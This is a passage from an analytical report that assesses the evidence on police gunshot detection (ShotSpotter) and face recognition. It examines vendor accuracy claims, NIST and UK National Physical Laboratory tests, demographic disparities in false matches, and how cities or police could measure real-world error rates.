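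Although ShotSpotter missed these shootings, it also detects some that nobody else reports. The company argues that the great majority of shootings go unreported. SoundThinking's *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* notes that 752 of 964 alerts there, or 78 percent, had no matching 911 call, and describes them as 752 instances of gunfire that police would otherwise have missed. But that is true only if every alert was gunfire. If a third of those 752 alerts were gunfire, along with all the alerts that had a matching call, 54 percent of the detected gunfire would have gone unreported. A much-cited finding that residents of Washington, DC, reported only 12 percent of gunfire has the same weakness, because the researchers used ShotSpotter's data to count the gunfire.

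Confirmed shootings suggest a lower figure. Nobody had called 911 about 26 percent of those in Durham or 27 percent of those that ShotSpotter reported in New York in June 2023. These percentages are probably too low, since a shooting that nobody reports is also less likely to have a witness who can confirm it. But even a quarter of confirmed shootings is a substantial contribution, and that figure doesn't depend on the alerts being right.

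### Response times and investigations

Most reviews find that police arrive sooner after an alert, but the size of the gain depends on what alerts are compared with. In New York, publicly available figures suggested a five-minute advantage, based on a comparison with 911 calls about all critical incidents, including robberies and burglaries. When the New York City Comptroller's auditors compared June 2023 alerts only with calls about shots fired outdoors, response times averaged 3 minutes 50 seconds for alerts and 5 minutes 28 seconds for calls, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds.

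Police objected that the clock for a 911 call starts when the phone is answered, and people may hesitate before they dial. This is a fair point, and the auditors' own figures allow a rough correction. ShotSpotter took 43 seconds on average to send an alert, so police arrived 4 minutes 33 seconds after the bang. If callers took d seconds to reach 911:

time saved = (d + 328) − (43 + 230) = d + 55 seconds

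If a caller took two minutes to call, ShotSpotter would be ahead by nearly three minutes. The average caller would have to wait more than four minutes for ShotSpotter to be five minutes ahead.

In Durham, Cook and Soliman compared the area covered by sensors with the rest of the city before and after the sensors went live. Police raised the priority of gunfire reports citywide on the same day, so response times fell everywhere, but the median fell by 74 seconds more in the covered area. The extra improvement was greatest for the slowest responses, at about three and a half minutes at the 90th percentile. The effect of an alert was probably larger than these differences, because two-thirds of the calls in the comparison had no alert.

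Faster arrival did not improve investigations of shootings that residents also reported. Arrests, evidence and witness interviews improved no more in the covered area than elsewhere. The benefit came from 73 confirmed shootings that police heard about only from ShotSpotter, which they found by answering 825 alerts. Those shootings led to six related arrests, and police collected evidence in 71 of them. In another case, officers reached a man with life-threatening wounds in under four minutes and stopped the bleeding. ShotSpotter plausibly saved his life, but this cannot be proved because a 911 call came less than a minute after the alert.

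Durham's records show that police found evidence after 9 percent of ShotSpotter-only alerts and 12 percent of 911 calls, counting all reports, confirmed or not. SoundThinking says independent research shows that its alerts are three times more likely than 911 calls to turn up evidence. A ratio like that can arise from counting only confirmed shootings. Among those in Durham, police collected evidence in 97 percent of the ShotSpotter-only cases and 35 percent of those with a 911 call. Police usually need physical evidence to confirm a shooting that only a microphone reported, so almost every confirmed case of that kind will have some.

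In Detroit, even basic facts have been hard to establish. Tian An Wong, a mathematician at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, and colleagues used a public records request to obtain the outcomes of 5,853 alerts from the city's first deployment, up to November 2022. Wong told The Conversation (2026) that police recovered a gun after 798 alerts, or 14 percent, but made an arrest after only two, and that response times did not change. Detroit's police chief has given two different figures for arrests in 2025, 78 and 256. In *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate*, SoundThinking counts 373 arrests for 2024.

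The figures cover different years, and the system expanded in between, so they don't strictly contradict one another. But it would be strange for police to recover guns after 798 alerts and arrest almost nobody, which suggests that the arrest records were incomplete. Wong's team has requested the later data. Wong also cautions against using arrests to measure success without knowing what people were arrested for.

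Patrol cars' GPS records show more precisely what officers do. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), a federally funded study of Kansas City and Chicago, used these records to time cars from when they came within 500 meters of a reported shooting. In Kansas City, officers answering reports of shots fired covered this distance about two minutes faster after an alert than after a 911 call, and stopped 36 meters from the reported location instead of 55. In Chicago, the gains were 10 seconds and less than 5 meters. A more precise location should help officers find casings, but it may not help much in a dense city with short blocks.

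### Has gunshot detection reduced shootings?

SoundThinking's marketing cites a 46 percent drop in violent crime in Cincinnati. In its reply on Fayetteville, however, the company denies ever claiming that ShotSpotter can deter gunfire by itself. In its reply on Detroit, it describes ShotSpotter as an alert system, comparable to 911 or a fire alarm, and not "a gun violence reduction tool." That description is relevant to any city buying the system to reduce shootings.

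Piza and colleagues compared each area covered by gunshot sensors with a group of streets elsewhere in the same city. They weighted the street segments so that the group had the same history of shootings and other relevant characteristics as the covered area before the sensors were installed. In Kansas City, police collected 30 percent more ballistic evidence than expected from the comparison group, but shootings with victims did not change.

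For Chicago, the same report lists about 16 more fatal shootings and 78 more nonfatal ones in covered areas than expected. The microphones are unlikely to have caused this difference, so the comparison streets were probably not a good enough match. A later analysis compared whole police districts and found no effect. A research summary by Piza, also titled *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, therefore reports that the technology had no effect on shootings in either city or on the share of cases police solved, although police recovered more guns.

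The number of 911 calls about gunfire is a misleading measure of success. In the part of Kansas City covered by the sensors, these calls were 22 percent lower than expected. In Detroit, according to Wong, they fell by 47 percent after the installation and returned to their previous level about a year later. There may have been less gunfire, or residents may have assumed that the sensors would report it for them.

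Some studies are more favorable. *Shootings, seizures, and speed* (Boehme, Olson and colleagues, 2025) found that nonfatal shootings in Columbia, South Carolina, declined relative to comparison areas and that police seized more guns, but found no change in fatal shootings. An evaluation in Winston-Salem estimated a 24 percent reduction in violent gun crime. In Cincinnati, the criminologist Dennis Mares compared census tracts with and without sensors and estimated that gun assaults fell by 46 percent, which is probably the source of the company's figure. His study is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but its result differs greatly from those in most other cities.

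In *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, Davis and colleagues compared Detroit neighborhoods that received sensors in March 2021 with others that received them in October 2022. The comparison is sensible because police had chosen both groups for coverage. Violent crime was 6.5 percent lower in the first group and nonviolent crime was 8.5 percent higher. Both results pass only a lenient test of statistical significance, under which chance alone would produce a difference that large up to one time in ten. Davis and colleagues conclude that the technology reduces violent crime, but the evidence that it increases nonviolent crime meets the same standard.

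Reporting "no effect" can also overstate the evidence. Durham's covered area averaged 62 shootings with victims a year from 2019 to 2022. Even if the underlying risk never changed, chance would typically move that number up or down by about eight, the square root of 62. A 10 percent reduction would prevent about six shootings, too few to distinguish from chance. The number would have to fall by about a quarter in one year to stand out. Cook and Soliman therefore decline to estimate an effect on crime. They make the same criticism of the best-known national study, which covered 68 large counties and found no significant effect on gun homicides, because its margin of error included both a 10 percent reduction and a 10 percent increase.

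This matters because a very small effect could justify the cost. The Durham pilot cost about $225,000 in fees and dispatch software. The US Environmental Protection Agency values a life saved at $11.4 million when it weighs regulations, so by that standard saving one life every fifty years would justify the cost, not counting officers' time. No evaluation of a single city could detect such a small benefit. VerBruggen uses a similar argument to defend the technology in cities with a lot of gun violence. The argument has some merit, but it could be used to defend almost any police program, and the same margins of error are also consistent with harm, for instance if officers responding to false alerts reach other emergencies late. A city should also consider what else could save a life for $225,000.

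### How to narrow the range

Finding out how many alerts are gunfire is much easier than measuring an effect on crime, and it does not require waiting for years of data. The most direct method would be a blind review, in which independent experts classify the recordings from 385 unconfirmed alerts drawn at random. SoundThinking says Chicago police had access to the recordings.

The experts would make mistakes, so the city should measure how often. It can do this by mixing in recordings from the same sensors with known answers, such as test shots and fireworks set off for the purpose. Then:

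q = (share of clips called gunfire − experts' false positive rate) / (experts' recall − experts' false positive rate)

Suppose the experts recognize 90 percent of the test shots, mistake 20 percent of the fireworks for guns, and call 62 percent of the unconfirmed alerts gunfire. Then q, the share of unconfirmed alerts that really were gunfire, is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 60 percent. With New York's figures for June 2023, precision would be 62 percent, plus or minus about 6 percentage points if the experts' error rates are known accurately. The range of possible values would shrink from 82 points to about 12. If the experts could barely tell guns from fireworks, the denominator would be close to zero and the result useless, but the city would have learned that the company's employees are probably guessing too.

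Access to data is the main obstacle. Divya Ramjee, who worked with Wong on the Detroit study, told The Conversation that SoundThinking treats raw sensor audio as proprietary and shares only short clips of incidents with police. She also said that contracts generally limit how cities may store, analyze or release the data. The short clips would be enough for this test if the contract let the city give them to outside experts.

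Police could also search more thoroughly after a random sample of alerts, by returning in daylight, checking cameras and knocking on doors. This could raise the bottom of the range but not lower the top, since even a perfect search may find nothing after a real shot. If careful searches confirmed 40 percent of the sampled alerts, compared with 13 percent for routine searches, the city would know that routine searches had missed much of the evidence.

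A live-fire trial is the best way to measure missed shots, provided that it covers difficult places such as courtyards and busy streets, and that the company's employees don't know when it is happening. Even if the trial included fireworks and backfires, it would not by itself show what share of alerts are real gunshots, because that also depends on how common each sound is in the city. If a detector reports 95 percent of gunshots and 5 percent of fireworks, 90 percent of its alerts would be correct where there are two fireworks for every gunshot, but only 66 percent where there are ten. The city would therefore need to sample recordings at different times of year, including the weeks around the Fourth of July.

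## What do laboratory tests of face recognition show?

Face recognition is easier to test than gunshot detection because testers have much better ground truth. A government that has photographed the same traveler twice usually knows that both pictures show the same person, so it can count a system's mistakes without relying on complaints or on what officers find. Such tests show that the best software rarely fails to find a person whose good photograph is in the database. When the person isn't in the database, how often the software wrongly picks someone else depends on settings that vendors often leave out of their claims.

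### Checking a face and searching for one

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. In a one-to-one check, it compares a face with a single photograph, such as a traveler's passport picture. In a one-to-many search, which police need to identify a suspect, it compares an unknown face with every photograph in a database.

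Searching a database is harder than comparing two photographs because each photograph in the database is another chance for a false match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ranks one-to-one algorithms at a setting where one in a million comparisons of different people gives a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At that setting, a search of 12 million photographs for someone who isn't among them would return 12 wrong people on average. For only three in every 1,000 such searches to return anyone, the software could make no more than one false match in 4 billion comparisons (0.003 / 12,000,000). This calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, which isn't quite true, but it shows why an excellent one-to-one result doesn't establish that a system can search accurately.

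Two rates describe a search system. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone above the threshold. Here is how they might change in an invented system, with 1,000 searches of each kind:

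| Threshold | Right person returned | TPIR | Someone returned for an absent person | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 998 | 99.8% | 1,000 | 100% |
| Low | 990 | 99% | 300 | 30% |
| Medium | 975 | 97.5% | 30 | 3% |
| High | 950 | 95% | 3 | 0.3% |

A small change in the threshold can greatly change the false positive identification rate (FPIR). *Annex 16*, part of a 2019 NIST study, gives the settings for one algorithm searching for white men. Lowering the threshold by 11 percent, from 3.358 to 2.987, raised the FPIR from 0.03 percent to 30 percent.

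The FPIR in the first row of the table is 100 percent by design. Investigators often switch the threshold off and ask for a fixed number of candidates, say the 50 most similar faces, for an officer to look through. The software then always returns somebody.

### Clearview's perfect score

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells police a face search engine built on billions of photographs copied from websites and social media. In October 2019 a panel of three people rated it "100% accurate". Their *Accuracy Test Report* (Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn, 2019) describes a test on 834 legislators (all 535 members of Congress and 299 state legislators from California and Texas). The panel searched Clearview's 2.8 billion images using public photographs of each legislator and looked at the two highest-ranked matches, checking the source web page where necessary. Every match showed the right person.

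Finding no misses in 834 searches is reasonable evidence of a high TPIR for people like these legislators. By the rule of three, it puts the miss rate below about 0.36 percent. But legislators are unusually easy to find because so many well-lit pictures of them are online. Haskins and Mac, who obtained the report for BuzzFeed News, pointed out that the database may even have contained the photographs that the panel used as queries, and finding a second copy of the same picture is much easier than recognizing a face.

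The test provides no evidence about false positives for people who are not in the database, because the panel never searched for such a person. If Clearview had used no threshold and returned the two most similar faces every time, its FPIR would have been 100 percent, but it would still have scored 834 out of 834 as long as each legislator's own pictures were the closest matches. Yet Clearview also told police in a list of frequently asked questions that "you will almost never get a false positive", according to *Face Recognition Is Far from the Sci-Fi Super-Tool Its Sellers Claim*, an analysis by the US watchdog group POGO.

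Jacob Snow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), raised this objection when Haskins and Mac asked about the report. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, replied that the company had passed a harder test than the ACLU's because its database was more than 100,000 times larger. A larger database contains more lookalikes that could be ranked above the right person, but it is also more likely to contain that person. Making the database larger also doesn't test what happens when the person is absent from it. Clearview could have measured false positives by excluding every picture of half the legislators from the database and searching for them again.

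The panel also reported that accuracy was consistent across all racial and demographic groups, but it published no results by group. If a group included 30 of the legislators and the system found all of them, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as about 10 percent.

None of the three appears to have had experience with face recognition. Lippman is a former chief judge of New York State, Cassimatis an artificial intelligence researcher and Renn an urban analyst. Expertise would have helped in designing the test, though recognizing a senator doesn't require it. Lippman and Cassimatis told Haskins and Mac that they weren't paid, but both came to the work through personal connections to Clearview's founders.

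### The test that Clearview claimed to follow

The panel wrote that it had used "the same basic methodology" as a 2018 ACLU test of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, but it had done the opposite in the most important respect. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the ACLU searched for all 535 members of Congress in a database of 25,000 arrest photographs. The members were not supposed to be in the database, so the ACLU counted matches as errors. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, an FPIR of 5.2 percent. The ACLU could not measure the TPIR because none of its searches was for someone known to be in the database.

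Rekognition wrongly matched 5.2 percent of the members, but its error rate per comparison was much lower. The search involved about 13.4 million comparisons, so if each of the 28 members matched one arrest photograph, the software was wrong about once in 480,000 comparisons.

Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of color, who made up about 20 percent of Congress. The software falsely matched roughly 10 percent of the members of color and 4 percent of the others. If race made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur less than 2 percent of the time. However, the eleven false matches of members of color are too few to measure the size of the gap.

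Amazon objected that the ACLU had left Rekognition at its default confidence threshold of 80 percent. Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, replied for the company that this default suited many general uses but not public safety, for which Amazon recommended 99 percent. Wood added that police almost always use the software to narrow the list of candidates for a human reviewer. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reported that Amazon repeated the experiment at 99 percent with more than 30 times as many faces and misidentified no member of Congress.

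The ACLU answered that 80 percent was Amazon's default, that Amazon did not ask customers what they were using the service for, and that its website showed the same setting for verifying people's identities. A day later, the ACLU (2018) noted that Amazon had raised its recommendation for police from 95 to 99 percent overnight. A 2017 guide to searching arrest photographs, which Amazon wrote with an Oregon sheriff's office, used 85 percent.

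Amazon was right that a false positive rate means little without the threshold, and its larger database made the second experiment more demanding. But any vendor can eliminate false positives by setting the threshold so high that the system returns nobody. Finding no false matches at 99 percent is impressive only if Rekognition also finds most people who are in the database at that threshold. Searching for members of Congress among arrested people cannot show that. The ACLU was right about the default threshold, because customers who never change it get its error rate.

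A threshold of 80 or 99 percent isn't necessarily the probability that a match is correct. Each vendor defines its own scale, so the 99.6 percent threshold in the Clearview report isn't comparable with Amazon's figures. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the scientist who leads NIST's face tests, gives several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from the French company Idemia scored the pair at 6,803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it at 0.4118, and both scores indicate a strong match. A 2014 algorithm from the Japanese company NEC scored it at 0.562, which wasn't high enough to count as a strong match.

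### How NIST tests algorithms

NIST avoids many of these problems by running every algorithm on the same photographs and reporting both kinds of error. Participation is voluntary and free. Developers submit compiled software that NIST can run but not read, which protects their trade secrets. NIST does not share the photographs, so developers cannot train on them or choose easy ones.

NIST tests one-to-one checks and one-to-many searches in separate tracks. In the search track, it reports results without a threshold, which it calls investigation, and with one, which it calls identification. The usual identification ranking fixes the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.3 percent and compares how many people each algorithm misses, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. This prevents a vendor from lowering its miss rate by allowing more false positives.

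Clearview first entered NIST's tests in 2021, in the one-to-one track, although its product does one-to-many searches. Ton-That said in Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* that when the company began its submission, NIST required a passing one-to-one score before a search entry, and that only the one-to-one track gave results by race. NIST did have that requirement, but lifted it in August 2021. Singal (2026) reported in October, in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, that NIST had again set a minimum one-to-one accuracy for new entrants. In the 2021 test, Clearview placed in the top five in every category except mugshots, where it came 11th.

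Clearview AI entered the search track soon afterward and announced that its algorithm had matched mugshots with 99.85 percent accuracy in a database of 12 million and ranked first among US vendors. This is far better evidence than the panel's report, since NIST chose the photographs and did the scoring. But the figure comes from investigation mode, where every search returns a candidate even if the person isn't in the database. Like the panel's 100 percent, it is a true positive identification rate (TPIR), which doesn't measure false positives.

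The chance that the top candidate an officer sees is the right person depends on how many suspects are in the database. The precision formula also gives this chance, with the share of searches that are for people in the database as the base rate, the TPIR as recall and the FPIR as the false positive rate. The table shows the approximate percentages for Clearview's 99.85 percent without a threshold and for an invented system with a TPIR of 99 percent and an FPIR of 0.3 percent.

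| Searches for people in the database | Right, no threshold | Right, FPIR of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 97% |
| 1% | 1% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 25% |

If half of a department's suspects are in its database, half of the top candidates will be innocent people, even with an algorithm that is 99.85 percent accurate. The last two rows are closer to the case of a camera scanning a crowd for a short list of wanted people, where even a strict threshold leaves many false matches.

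### Differences between groups

In NIST's most influential result, false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. These figures come from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, December 2019), which compared 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

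With good application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. In US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had higher rates than men across algorithms and datasets. A few very accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups.

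Grother and colleagues also explain how a report can hide such differences. Most agencies use one threshold for everybody. If a researcher instead sets each group's threshold to equalize false positive rates, and then compares only misses, the results omit the largest differences that are still present in the agency's system.

Those algorithms are now seven years old, and the best current ones make far fewer errors, but the differences between demographic groups remain. In the June 2026 talk, Grother showed a case in which a threshold meant to give an FPIR of one in 500 gave about one in 16 for East Asian women and roughly one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences also persist in September's one-to-one results.

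### The newest results

NIST has since renamed its program the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and the top algorithms have become very accurate. In 2025, NEC recorded an error rate of 0.07 percent on a database of 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among photos of 12 million other people and had ten algorithms search for it. They found it using pictures of him taken in shadow, from steep angles and even in full profile, but failed with some others.

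The leading algorithms are also close in accuracy. In August, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) described narrowing gaps between them. That month IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in all types of mugshot search and in matching visa photographs with border photographs, where it had cut errors by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reported that by mid-September TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, had risen sharply on the search leaderboard. A first-place ranking may therefore not last as long as the contract it helps a vendor win. It may also make little practical difference. An algorithm that misses 0.10 percent of people instead of 0.07 percent misses three more in every 10,000 searches.

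### What the tests leave out

Grother argues that a face recognition search will succeed if the agency uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, and the image is of good enough quality and hasn't been manipulated. Even then, there are exceptions such as twins. NIST controls most of these conditions in its tests, but an agency has to find out whether they hold in its own work.

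The agency's database may be larger, older or messier than NIST's. When Clearview announced its result on 12 million mugshots, its own database had more than 10 billion images. Old photos are also harder to match, particularly if the person was young when photographed. In a NIST test, Clearview's algorithm from February 2024 missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose stored photos were taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. NIST also cannot tell a police department what share of its suspects are in the department's database.

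Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother showed that very low resolution can make an algorithm give two strangers' faces a high similarity score, and that turning the head away from the camera increases both kinds of error. A threshold that gives an FPIR of 0.3 percent on mugshots may therefore give a much higher one on frames from a security camera. NIST tests algorithms on webcam and border photographs as well as mugshots, and separately on video of people who aren't posing, so a buyer should look for the category closest to its own images.

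An agency may not be running the version of an algorithm that NIST tested. Developers can submit prototypes, and when Clearview announced its first NIST results, it was still rolling out the algorithm to customers. An agency with an old contract may be using software from years ago. The agency may also use a different threshold. According to Grother, a Clearview user whose search returns nothing can lower the threshold and search again. For an officer who always does that, the relevant FPIR is the one at the lower threshold.

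Finally, NIST's algorithm tests don't include the officer who reviews the candidates. People are often bad at comparing strangers' faces, especially when tired or rushed, though they can sometimes rule out a match by spotting a small feature that the software missed. In investigation mode, the reviewer is the only protection against a false positive:

false positive rate of the whole process = FPIR of the software × share of false candidate lists from which the reviewer picks someone

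If reviewers pick someone from one in ten lists that don't contain the suspect, the rate is 100 percent × 10 percent, or 10 percent. A better algorithm would not reduce the 100 percent, and it might raise the 10 percent by finding more convincing lookalikes.

### What a top rank entitles a vendor to claim

A vendor with a top NIST rank can fairly claim that a specific version of its algorithm missed a certain share of the people in a particular set of photographs, and that few or no competitors did better. The claim applies to the date, FPIR and database size of that test. It is valuable because a buyer can check it on NIST's website and compare it directly with rival vendors' claims.

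Vendors usually leave most of these details out of their marketing. Because NIST ranks algorithms in many categories, several companies can be first at once. Innovatrics advertises a place in the global top 10 and highlights two categories. ROC (2025) calls itself the leading American-made option, which excludes foreign competitors. These claims can be true, but buyers need to know whether the category a vendor chose resembles their own task.

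Other claims go beyond what NIST measured. Clearview said the tests confirmed the accuracy and reliability of its "platform", but NIST tested an algorithm on NIST's own photographs. It didn't test Clearview's database or how police use the platform. IDEMIA says its ranking for fairness in false positives lets customers be "confident that they comply with the most demanding AI regulations". A low FPIR across groups may help with compliance, but it doesn't establish that a police force is using the system lawfully.

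A vendor cannot claim NIST's approval. Grother said in his talk that the benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement advice, and NIST's reports disclaim any endorsement of the products they name. In 2019, Grother and colleagues advised system owners to measure how the algorithm they use performs on their own images, with a testing laboratory's help if necessary. The buyer should include searches for people it knows are not in the database and have its own officers review the results.

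## How accurate is face recognition as police use it?

The most informative public test of face recognition software that police use comes from Britain. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested the program that searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025, shows that the software almost always found the right person when given a good photograph. But at settings loose enough to find nearly everyone, it also returned wrong people, far more often when the search photograph showed a Black or Asian person than a white one.

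### The test of the national database's software

The software is version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan ID, from the German company Cognitec. NPL searched with photographs of 401 people who had agreed to take part, recruited from police cadets and agencies for actors and film extras. London's Metropolitan Police had taken or collected the pictures in 2022 for an earlier test. Some resembled custody photographs, and the others were selfies, ordinary camera pictures and phone pictures like those an officer might take on the street. To make the database realistic, NPL added about 180,000 real custody photographs as filler, roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men.

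NPL ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose custody-style pictures were in the database. It then removed those pictures and ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers. Clearview's panel did not test searches for people who were absent from the database.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It ranked the right person second in two others and couldn't process the photograph in the last. That is a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 99.9 percent, but the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is always 100 percent without a threshold. The table shows how both rates changed when NPL applied a threshold.

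| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Which row applies depends on the threshold that police use, which the authorities have refused to disclose. The *Summary* (2025) of the test by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, gives a TPIR of over 99 percent at the police's operational setting. In NPL's results, the software reached that level only at a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range. The FPIR there was at least 2.7 percent. The *Summary* gives no FPIR and mentions only that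 "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to include some groups incorrectly. Vendors present their results in much the same way.

These results also come from good photographs. NPL cropped the pictures so that each face was large and sharp, and most volunteers faced the camera. Police search with images from security cameras, dashcams, doorbells and social media. Scottish police ran 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. Only 2 percent produced a match. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that the commissioner blamed poor custody photographs, many of them unusable for face recognition. Many suspects may also have been missing from the database, which would lower the match rate even if the software worked perfectly.

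### Who is at risk of a false match?

At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a wrong person in 9.9 percent of searches for Black women who were not in the database, but in only 0.4 percent of such searches for Black men. This error rate was also higher for volunteers in their twenties (5.2 percent) than for those over 41 (0.1 percent).

News reports said that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. The gap is much too large to be chance, but the ratio is unreliable because the white women's rate of 0.1 percent represents about one false positive in 800 searches. One more false positive would have halved the ratio. At a setting of 0.75 the ratio was 12, and at 0.70 it was about 5, even though the gap in percentage points was much wider at those settings.

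Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false positives in the test but made the software's misses more unequal across groups. It found 98 percent of the Asian volunteers, 91 percent of the white volunteers and 87 percent of the Black volunteers, but only 83 percent of the Black men. A miss may leave a crime unsolved, while a false positive may put an innocent person under suspicion, so a police force could reasonably accept a gap in misses to avoid a gap in false positives.

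As NPL points out, a false match harms someone whose custody photograph is in the database, not the person in the search photograph, and the two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. NPL therefore calculated who would wrongly appear as the top candidate if suspects had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9 percent of the wrong candidates but only about 1 percent of arrests. White men made up 29 percent of the wrong candidates and 69 percent of arrests.

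### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

The real database is about 106 times as large as NPL's, which matters even at 0.9, where NPL saw no false positives. By the rule of three, zero in 3,914 searches is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/3,914, or 0.08 percent. If false matches grow in proportion to the size of the database:

0.077% × (19,000,000 / 180,000) = about 8%

So a threshold that produced no errors in the laboratory could return a wrong person for up to one in twelve suspects (about 8 percent) who are not in the database, though the real rate might be close to zero. A briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the database at 16.5 million records, which would lower the upper limit to 7 percent.

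But the limit is probably too low, because the 3,914 searches are not independent. They involve only 401 faces, and a person who has no lookalike in the database will pass all ten or so searches. The most cautious approach is to count each volunteer as one trial, which raises the limit to 3/401, or 0.75 percent. At rates this high, simple multiplication exaggerates, since some searches would return several wrong people and still count once. With k for the number of times larger the real database is, a better formula is:

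FPIR in the large database = 1 − (1 − FPIR in the small database)^k

With k at 106, a false positive rate of 0.75 percent becomes 55 percent. The test therefore provides almost no assurance about false positives in a database of 19 million, even at the strictest threshold.

All of this assumes that each added photograph is as likely as the others to cause a false match, which NPL did not test. Some products adjust their scores to the size of the database, and with those products the FPIR would grow more slowly. The mix of people in the database also matters. NPL used equal numbers from each group, but if the real database resembles the arrest figures, it contains about 190,000 photographs of Black women, 6 times as many as in the test, and 13 million of white men, about 440 times as many.

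If people are falsely matched only with others of their own sex and ethnicity, the 9.9 percent FPIR for Black women at a threshold of 0.8 would rise to about 49 percent in the real database. For white men, NPL found no false positives at that threshold in about 840 searches, but it could easily have missed a rate of 0.1 percent, which would rise to 35 percent in the real database. In actual use, then, the software might make many more mistakes about everyone than it did in the test, but treat the groups less unequally.

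Some evidence suggests that errors grow more slowly than this. At 0.8, the formula raises the overall FPIR from 2.7 percent to 94 percent, so nearly every search should return a possible match, but only 56 percent did in 2024. Perhaps blurry images get lower scores, or the software handles a large database better than the formula implies.

Police could measure the real rate without such assumptions. They could ask 385 volunteers who have never been in custody to walk past ordinary security cameras, then search the real database for them at the usual threshold. Every candidate the search returned would be a false positive, and the measured rate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A larger and more varied group would allow comparisons by sex and ethnicity.

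The size of the database depends partly on policy. Computer Weekly reports that it contains many custody photographs that police had no legal right to keep. One commissioner estimated hundreds of thousands, and another thought there were probably several million. If errors grow in proportion to the database's size, deleting 3 million of the 19 million photographs would prevent roughly one false match in six, and the people in those photographs would no longer be at risk of being falsely matched.

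### A stricter threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. In September 2024 the chiefs learned that NPL had found more false matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the old threshold was back the next month.

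The strength of the forces' argument depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 percent of the correct matches. If the forces made the same change and lost the same share, no more than about 15 percent of their searches had been returning the right person at the old setting, and another 41 percent had been returning only wrong people. Nearly three-quarters of the searches that seemed to provide a lead would then have returned only wrong people.

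The forces' complaint is more convincing if their images were much worse than NPL's. A correct match on a blurry image gets a lower score, so a strict threshold would discard more of the people police were looking for. Police could have tested this by taking a random sample of the searches that lost their candidates under the stricter threshold and checking whether investigators had linked any of those candidates to the crime. Wilding and Boffey mention no such check. The council was persuaded by the number of possible matches, which rises with every false positive.

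Leads can be useful even if most are wrong, particularly in a rape or murder case where police have nothing else. An officer can dismiss many wrong candidates quickly. But Pete Fussey, who independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether face recognition "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

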